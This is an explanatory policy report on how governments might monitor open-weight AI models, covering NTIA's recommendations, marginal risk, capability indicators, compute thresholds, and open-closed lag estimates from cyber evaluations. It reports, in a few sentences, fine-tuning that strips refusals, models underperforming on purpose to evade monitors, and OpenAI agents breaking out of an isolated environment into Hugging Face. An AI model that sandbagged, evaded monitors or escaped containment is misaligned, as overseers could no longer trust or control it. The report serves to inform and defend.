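# Government monitoring regimes for deciding when to restrict open weights

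## Open weights and the case for watching before restricting

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot has two main parts, an architecture, which is the plan of the calculations it performs, and a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs it on examples (for a large language model, trillions of fragments of text) and adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the developer's objective. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model. Some companies keep the weights of their best models private and offer only a hosted service; these are closed models. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the release usually leaves out the training data and the training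 pipeline.

Governments have to decide whether to leave developers free to publish model weights. One option is to allow publication for now, watch for signs of danger, and restrict it if they appear. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, recommended this approach and gave its reasons in a July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

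### What publication allows, and why nobody can undo it

People who download a model's weights can do things that customers of a hosted service mostly cannot. They can fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data, perhaps in a language the developer neglected. They can also shrink it by storing the weights at lower precision, or merge it with another model. All of this costs far less than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to keep growing. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending records to the developer. Some safety research also requires the weights, because researchers cannot study a model's internal workings through a chat window.

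The same freedom applies to safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this at OpenAI on gpt-oss shortly before the company released it. They trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks.

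Closed models have weak safeguards too. Users talk them out of refusing ("jailbreaking"), and some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. But the developer of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, block an account, or fix a flaw for every user at once. A developer that has published weights can't see how people use them, and a fixed version reaches only those who choose to install it.

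Once a developer has released a model's weights, there is also no way for anyone to take them back. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that passes data directly between users, with no central server to shut down. A distribution site such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but not the copies people have already downloaded. A developer that keeps its weights closed can still release them at any time.

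Model size qualifies this a little. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so takedown requests and cloud providers can place some limits on their use. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Fewer people can therefore exploit a dangerous release, but the release still can't be reversed.

### Marginal risk

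Much of the harm that people could do with an open-weight model is also possible without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as web search. A language model that recites facts about a pathogen adds very little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. An image model that users can fine-tune to make sexual pictures of a particular person adds a good deal, because older tools took more skill and users can easily get around any guardrail on open weights.

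The method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes how large the risk already is, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong. It meant that, in early 2024, the research could not establish an added risk from open models for most kinds of misuse, but it did not show that the added risk was small either.

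NTIA adopted the idea and set a demanding test, under which a risk counted as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed models, other technologies, and the open-weight models already in circulation. The last comparison follows from the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. A restriction can affect only unpublished models, so it can prevent only the risk they would add.

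It also gives the test a moving baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the result as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs undetected. In OpenAI's own comparison on outside biology tests, the versions of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately trained for harm scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that anyone could already download. They judged the addition small, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. If ten releases in a row each beat the last by four points, no single step would look alarming, but the total increase would be forty points. OpenAI had some protection against this because it also measured gpt-oss against a fixed capability level in its own safety policy. A government that looked only at margins would have no such protection. NTIA recognized part of the problem, writing that the existence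 of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

### The question put to NTIA, and three possible answers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6, which the Federal Register (2023) prints in full, concerns models with widely available weights. It lists both their value for innovation and the dangers they can pose to security, for instance when someone strips out a model's safeguards. It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the official who heads NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with policy recommendations. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. (President Trump's administration rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.)

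The order confined the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition left out most of the image generators that people use to make intimate pictures of others, because those models are too small. NTIA admitted this limitation.

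The agency weighed three policies, which it sets out with their advantages and drawbacks in the chapter published online as NTIA's *Policy Approaches*.

The government could restrict publication by banning the release of certain weights, controlling their export, licensing the firms that receive them, or requiring developers to widen access in stages. Restrictions would hinder malicious users and might keep rival states from building on the models. They would also slow research, including safety research, and might drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. Much of the risk would remain if developers elsewhere kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as it has protected some software code.

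At the other end, the government could accept openness by leaving the matter to industry, or promote it through subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least. NTIA's main objection was that the government would be less able to understand the risks as they developed, and so less prepared to respond if a model turned out to be dangerous.

The middle option was to evaluate models continuously and build the capacity to respond. NTIA favored it because it gives the government time to hire staff and develop tests while the benefits of openness continue. But NTIA acknowledged that monitoring many sectors is expensive for the government, that reporting requirements burden small companies most, and that compelled disclosure can expose trade secrets. If done badly, monitoring could use up money without reducing risk much.

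NTIA chose the middle course. Its central finding was that the evidence on marginal risk was not enough to conclude that restrictions were "currently appropriate, nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". The agency did not find open weights either safe or dangerous. In practice, though, a finding of this form puts the burden of proof on those who favor restrictions, because publication stays free until somebody produces evidence against it.

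In a comment to NTIA, Anthony Barrett argued that developers should first offer a model in a restricted form, and should publish its weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm and they were sufficiently confident in their management of the risks. Barrett and NTIA faced the same uncertainty but chose different defaults. The best argument for Barrett's is that publishing weights is permanent, whereas a government can lift a mistaken restriction. The best argument for NTIA's is that restrictions have downsides from the first day and achieve little if other countries do not adopt them too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, calls the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

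NTIA also favored waiting because a ban on some or all open weights would cut off evidence the government needed. Researchers, regulators and companies learn about the technology by working with published models. This argument is persuasive against a broad ban but less so against a narrow one, because knowledge of what the next generation of models can do comes largely from tests on closed models, which a ban on publishing weights would not stop. NTIA observed that research on models already released supplies relatively little evidence about the risks of future ones.

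Evidence also doesn't accumulate just because weights are public. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found that the evaluation of one family followed all four practices they consider suited to open weights, while most followed none of them.

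The evidence behind the finding has also changed. In July 2024, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. During 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Such safeguards are most effective while the developer controls access, so open-weight models that reach the same level raise the question NTIA postponed, which is whether to restrict open weights.

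### The loop and what it depends on

NTIA recommended a repeating process with three steps. The government first collects evidence on the capabilities, risks and benefits of both open and closed models, and on the gap between them. It then evaluates that evidence by comparing indicators with thresholds, which it should have set in advance for each risk on its list. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the government considers acting. It may restrict access to the model, such as by banning all distribution or by allowing hosted release but not publication of the weights. It may also act on something other than the model, such as laboratory materials or email filters, if that would reduce the harm with fewer drawbacks. NTIA recommended either kind of intervention only when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits.

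A government that monitors open weights before restricting them has to choose what to measure and who will measure it, set a threshold for acting, and have a response available when that threshold is reached. The process can fail at any of these steps, but two conditions matter most.

Monitoring of open weights has to give warning before a model is released. In most policy areas, a regulator can wait for the first injuries and then recall the product. With open weights, a measurement that changes only after release can inform only the decision about the next model. NTIA conceded that, without better research and monitoring, the evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models in question. It proposed treating closed models as a preview, on the assumption that open-weight models would match them within months or years, and called that interval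 the "policymaking runway". In that time, officials have to notice a new capability, test it, agree on what it means and complete any legal steps. They would have no such interval if an open-weight developer reached a dangerous capability first.

The government also needs usable legal powers, and NTIA's advice on these was thin. The chapter on the three steps, NTIA's *Recommendations*, mentions the Export Administration Act and new legislation as possible routes to a restriction, but says the report does not consider legal authority in detail. It leaves the constitutional analysis for later. NTIA also concedes that restrictions on weights depend on agreement with other countries for much of their effect, and that the United States did not at the time have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. An agency in that position could detect a dangerous capability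 in a closed model, correctly conclude that an open-weight version was months away, and still have no lawful way to stop its publication.

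## What governments can measure: leading and lagging indicators

NTIA wanted the government to attach at least one leading indicator to every risk on its list. It defined leading indicators as signs of risks, benefits and capabilities that open-weight models will have but do not have yet. A lagging indicator changes only after a capability is public or a harm has happened, though it can still give early warning about the next model. Leading indicators can be social as well as technical. If a weapon needs a scarce chemical, for example, how easily people can buy the chemical may matter as much as any test score.

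### Signs before the weights are public

The earliest useful evidence comes from closed models. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has examined more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, some before release, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models up to October 2025. The best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. The institute also found that non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Because this comparison has a baseline, it comes closer to measuring marginal risk than a quiz score does.

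Such results are less reliable for predicting which capability will arrive first in open-weight models, which trailed by four to eight months in the institute's 2025 figures. The institute suspects that developers behind the frontier tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, and that open models have more trouble with long tasks. An official who followed only the popular benchmarks might therefore think open models are closer to autonomous hacking than they are.

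Officials who track only released models also detect advances in capability late. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on figures that Anthropic published in December 2026, describes three models that the company had not released. The newest, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scored 179.4.

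Measurements from inside the labs could serve as leading indicators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These might change before any new model appears. But they track the speed of development in general, so a government would still have to guess when a particular capability would reach open weights.

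Public announcements are more specific. When a developer says it will publish a model, officials can note the expected date, size and licence. They also learn that the developer intends to release these particular weights, which no test of a closed model can show. An announcement is good evidence that a release is coming, though developers sometimes postpone releases or change their minds. Some also publish without warning, so the lack of an announcement is poor evidence that no release is coming.

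### Why parameter and compute counts age

Governments can easily find out early how many weights, or parameters, a model has and how many arithmetic operations its training takes (its training compute). Both roughly predict capability, because bigger models with more training have usually been better. Executive Order 14110 defined dual-use models partly by parameter count, with a minimum in the tens of billions.

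NTIA already had a counterexample in July 2024. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, but a rule based on parameters would have covered only the older model, because Llama 3 8B's 8 billion parameters put it outside the definition.

Much of the explanation lies in the training data. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for training a language model as

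C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training run. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 8 × 10²³ operations. It trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³. A compute count would at least have ranked the two as near equals, though it would still have missed whatever Meta gained from better data and methods.

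Parameter counts work even less well across different kinds of model. Evo, a biological design tool that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, has about 7 billion parameters, and NTIA thought it met most of the other requirements for a dual-use model. Some biological design tools have only a few hundred million.

Compute counts also become outdated as indicators, though more slowly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model. Kaplan explains that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a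 developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. A commenter there pointed out that the word "most" allows for the very largest Claude models to have used more. Even so, a regulator who looked only at models above the threshold would have missed several of the year's important models.

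IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. Since June 2026 the company has proposed lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs, the figure the EU's AI Act already uses. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

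Lowering a compute threshold keeps it effective for longer, and the extra time can be estimated. NTIA cites an AI industry rule of thumb, "Mosaic's Law", that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls to a quarter each year. At that rate, the cost falls tenfold in about twenty months (log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years). Some of the saving comes from cheaper hardware, so the number of operations needed probably falls more slowly. The estimate is crude, but a fixed compute threshold clearly needs regular revision. Open-weight developers are especially likely to train models that fall below it, because those who match a closed model months later can use what the field has learned in between.

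NTIA observed that falling costs are a reason to broaden the definition, since models of a given size keep getting more capable, but also a reason to narrow it, since nobody can enforce a rule against everyone who owns a good computer.

Picking a different single number doesn't help much either. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, as one basis for limits on frontier development. Kaplan objects that it misses everything the later training adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but 机器之心 reports that it also scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers don't pay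 for low loss.

NTIA treated compute only as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. It listed other factors to consider alongside compute, such as a model's training data, the kinds of information it can process, how many people use it, and how it performs in tests.

### Testing the weights, and what the tests miss

Tests on the weights provide the most direct evidence about an open-weight model, but they give advance warning only if the developer runs them, or lets someone else run them, before publication.

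The main weakness of capability tests is that they often understate what a model can do. Testers seldom have the time or access for full elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance out of it. The UK AI Security Institute says its own results have this weakness because it often could not fine-tune the closed models it tested, did not give them as much computing power per question as they could use, and did not always build special tools for them.

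Scaffolding can greatly increase what a model can do. A scaffold is software that turns a model into an agent by letting it use tools, break a task into steps and check its work. The institute used SWE-bench, a set of real software-engineering problems, to compare the best model in a minimal scaffold with the best agent that outside developers had built. In late 2024, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, each new, stronger model in a basic scaffold had failed to match the best agent from the previous generation. A government that tested only the bare model would have underestimated what users could already do by more than one generation, although the gap has since narrowed on this benchmark.

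Fine-tuning by third parties matters more for open weights than for closed ones. The institute found that small open models could rival larger and more expensive ones at changing people's political opinions once researchers had trained them specifically for persuasion. Testing the original small models would not have shown this. Wallace and colleagues accounted for this problem by training gpt-oss for harmful uses before they tested it, but few developers do the same.

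Using closed models to preview open ones has the same flaw. Suppose a tester can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, and an open-weight model later gets the same score. Because anyone can fine-tune the open model, it may become more capable than the closed model appeared in testing.

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do so, but a failure may be due to the model, the prompt, the tools or the budget. Models can also deliberately underperform when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to evade automated monitors. Even a real success may exaggerate the danger, because controlled tests leave out the costs, delays and practical obstacles that an attacker would face.

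Governments can also measure how much effort it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. This varies widely among closed models. In two tests six months apart, the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a method that got one model to answer a broad range of forbidden biology questions, and over seven hours to find one for another model. Safeguards on open-weight models are quick to defeat because users can switch off both the trained-in refusals and any separate monitoring model.

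That result predicts that malicious users will get nearly all of a model's capability. It does little to distinguish one open-weight release from another, because it is much the same for each. It could become more useful if developers kept dangerous material out of the training data so that models never learned it. The institute reports early evidence that this can work, but is unsure how well it holds up in practice. A model without safeguards may also be willing to answer a question without knowing enough to answer it correctly, and so give a novice wrong instructions.

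### Downloads and recorded misuse

Downloads are the easiest thing to count once the weights are public. Hugging Face publishes download counts and hosts many of the modified versions that users upload. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. New models evidently spread fast, and a government could use download counts to decide which ones to test first.

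However, a model's popularity indicates little about how dangerous it is. Some models in that top ten were about 400 times larger than others. One company may download the same files many times for its own servers, and a single copy can serve thousands of people. Download counts also miss copies that users pass on directly, and the user who most worries a government needs to download the model only once.

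Recorded misuse is better evidence because it has already happened, but the record is very incomplete. Investigators have to discover an incident and then work out which model was involved. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety, since hardly anyone was tracking such misuse.

Developers of hosted models can often identify when their model was involved in an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own autonomous agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems (Carrier Management, 2026). It had been running them without the usual guardrails in an environment it intended to be isolated. Because OpenAI was running the agents, it could identify them as its own. With a downloaded model, there may be nobody able to make such a disclosure, so incident records will tend to overstate how dangerous closed models are relative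 to open ones.

### What vulnerability counts can and cannot show

Suppose a government wants to know whether open-weight models are making cyberattacks worse, and it decides to track software vulnerabilities. Data are plentiful because disclosed flaws are listed in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tally, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026, about 1.4% of the total, a share Cornelißen describes as stable.

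Attackers still exploit only a small, steady share of known flaws, but the number of known flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has too. The steady share is therefore only partly reassuring. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 670 flaws in 2025. The 2026 figure had reached double that with seven weeks of the year left.

The CVE total mostly reflects how hard people are looking for flaws. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes a majority of the increase to AI-assisted searching, much of it by researchers who want to get the flaws fixed. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions organisations clearing their backlogs and the general growth of software, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* adds that some cataloguers have been filling in old records. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* finds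 that monthly counts have climbed since 2017, and faster since October 2022. Simply comparing 2026 with an earlier year would therefore overstate AI's effect by including growth that was already under way.

Exploited flaws are closer to actual harm, but counts vary by source. Google's researchers recorded 141 from January to August 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). VulnCheck recorded 495 in the first half of 2026. The Next Web reports that, by VulnCheck's count, exploited flaws grew 10% from the previous six months while published flaws grew 45%, which would mean that the share of published flaws being exploited fell, at least until the summer.

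Measures of how quickly vulnerabilities are exploited differ even more in level, but they show that the time is falling. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security firm Recorded Future is clearly measuring something different, and its average time to exploit fell from 72 hours to 24, according to Carrier Management.

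To connect any of this to open weights, an analyst would have to establish that an attacker used AI, that the model was open-weight, and that the attacker could not have done as well with a closed model or ordinary tools. A CVE entry describes a flaw in a product and does not record which tools an attacker used.

Even the role of AI in general is hard to measure. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that somebody had found with AI's help, and attackers had exploited 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same as for all flaws, so attackers do not seem to prefer the ones AI finds. But this does not show whether attackers use AI themselves, since they can have a model turn a flaw that a human reported into a working attack. Google's researchers consider it possible that attackers are doing this by having models compare software before and after a fix. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in software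 made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. That speed suggests the attackers may have used AI, but it does not show whether they did or which model they used.

Attribution is easier for flaws that defenders find, because defenders have a reason to say how they found them and attackers who download a model do not. VulnCheck could credit 442 of the year's flaws, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, whose models are closed.

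The same 1.4% fits very different situations. Attackers might have used open-weight models to exploit half of the 1,363 flaws, or none of them. Open weights might even reduce exploitation overall, if defenders use downloaded models to fix more flaws than attackers use them to exploit. To tell these situations apart, a government would need forensic evidence from a sample of real attacks. Comparing the months before and after a major open-weight release would cost the government less but provide much weaker evidence, because closed models improve over the same months.

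### The indicators compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. "Attribution" means how firmly a government could link a change in the indicator to open weights in particular.

| Indicator | Warning time | Reliability | Attribution to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model capabilities | Months before a comparable open release; longer with access to internal models | Good on general direction, weaker on which capability arrives first | Indirect: a forecast |
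| Training compute | Months, if the developer reports the run early | Useful as a first filter; needs regular revision | None until the developer decides to publish |
| Announced releases | From none to months | Good when an announcement is specific; silence means little | Direct |
| Capability tests on the weights | Some before release, if testers get early access; otherwise only before harm | Success is strong evidence, failure is weak evidence | Direct |
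| Ease of removing safeguards | Same as for capability tests | High, but nearly the same result for every open-weight model | Direct |
| Downloads and derivative models | None before release; some before harm | Fair for popularity, poor for danger | Direct, but silent on who uses the model and why |
| Recorded misuse | None for the model involved | Strong for single cases, poor as a total | Only when investigators can identify the model |
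| Realised harm, such as exploited software flaws | None | Real events, but counts differ severalfold between sources | Very weak without forensic evidence |

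## How far open models trail closed ones

How much warning a government gets from tests on closed models depends on the length of NTIA's "policymaking runway". Researchers estimate this runway by measuring the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to test.

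### Measuring the lag

Imagine a chart with time along the bottom and test scores up the side. One line shows the best score that any closed model has reached so far, and another shows the best open-weight score. Both climb in steps, and the open-weight line usually runs below and to the right of the closed one. The lag is the horizontal distance between them at a given score:

lag = R − E(s)

Here s is the open-weight model's score, R is the date its weights became public, and E(s) is the release date of the earliest closed model that scored s or higher.

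Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. For other prominent open-weight models, the lag at release ranged from 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Amazon's Ergo).

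After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag was 93 days. Estimates of two and three months may therefore describe the same model on different dates.

Governments need to know how long a particular capability stays closed, and the lag formula gives only a minimum for this. Suppose closed models reach a score of 300 in January and 320 in April, and the next open-weight model comes out in June and scores 320. The formula matches it with the April model and gives a lag of two months, but the January model's capabilities took five months to reach open weights. The true wait is longer than the formula's figure when open-weight releases are rare and each one is a big leap.

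Some researchers report the gap in points as well as in time. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the general capability index from their research group, Epoch AI. They found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. Epoch had estimated a three-month lag in October 2025.

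How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast closed models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete (in human working time). The task length that closed models can handle doubled every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. If each doubling took three months instead, the same ratio would amount to a lag of only 2.4 months, and officials would lose nearly half their time even though open-weight models had got no closer in ability.

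### The UK study of July 2026

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how far two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trail closed models at cyberattacks. AISI chose these two because each might have been the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

Part of the study used tasks that each test one narrow skill, such as finding a flaw in code or working out what a compiled program does. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight would normally take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did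 about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of hacking ability.

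AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months from these results. It had earlier measured 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which scored below a seven-month-old closed model and so lags by at least seven months, possibly much more. V4-Pro's longer lag makes little difference to the runway, which ends when the first open-weight model catches up, but it shows how much the estimate depends on a single strong release.

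The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could pay V4-Pro to do about 45 such tasks for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which may partly make up for its weaker performance on hard ones. (AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.)

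AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The models' safeguards barely affected the results. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one involving reverse engineering, and AISI tried again a few times.

The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The networks had no active defenders, and the study doesn't show how far open-weight models trail in other areas, such as biology.

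The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Why the estimates differ

In October 2026, Epoch AI published another estimate of the gap in hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Raschka's figure for early December is only three months. The two estimates used different tests and different open-weight models, so it helps to compare the same model's results on different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open-weight models, applies the same matching method to a general index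 from Artificial Analysis and includes both models that AISI studied.

| Model | Lag on the general index | Lag on AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Lag on AISI's simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 4 months | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.2 months | 5 months | At least 7 months |

V4-Pro's lag of 2.2 months is the smallest recorded on that page, but the model was at least seven months behind on a test that required it to attack a whole network. The choice of test alone can therefore explain the difference between Raschka's estimate and Epoch's.

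One likely reason is that developers tune open models for well-known benchmarks, as AISI already suspected in its trends report. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public data and 8 to 10 months on those with private data. AISI doesn't publish the details of its high-risk tasks, which makes them harder to train for. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects the developers of Kimi K3 of tuning for benchmarks, and sees the longer lag on AISI's networks as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the difference between public and private benchmarks also supports his view.

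The lag also varies between hacking skills. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports figures published by Z.ai, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

Researchers also disagree about which closed models to count. Raschka counts only publicly available ones. This would exclude Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April 2026. Leaving out such models can make the date when closed models reached a given capability look later, which shortens the measured lag.

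The choice of end date has a smaller effect on the estimated gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open-weight model with closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, so part of the six to seven months may just be the time since that announcement.

For cyber policy, the estimates from AISI and Epoch are more useful than Raschka's because they measure the relevant skill. Lags of six or seven months also occur outside hacking. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly. It also includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A capability may therefore reach groups with data-centre hardware months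 before it reaches people with an ordinary gaming computer.

### A projection from the December 2026 test

The lag gives an estimate of when a new closed-model capability will reach open weights. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, provides an example. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated network the institute has built. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in.

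EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no security team, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

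GPT-6 Astra was the earlier of the two models to come out, so its date is the starting point. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI unveiled it on 3 September 2026. Adding each estimate of the lag gives these dates:

| Lag | Estimate it comes from | When an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka, general tests | Early December 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months | AISI, cyber, 2026 | Early January to early April 2027 |
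| 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, cyber | Early March to early April 2027 |
| 6 to 10 months | AISI, cyber, most of 2025 | Early March to early July 2027 |

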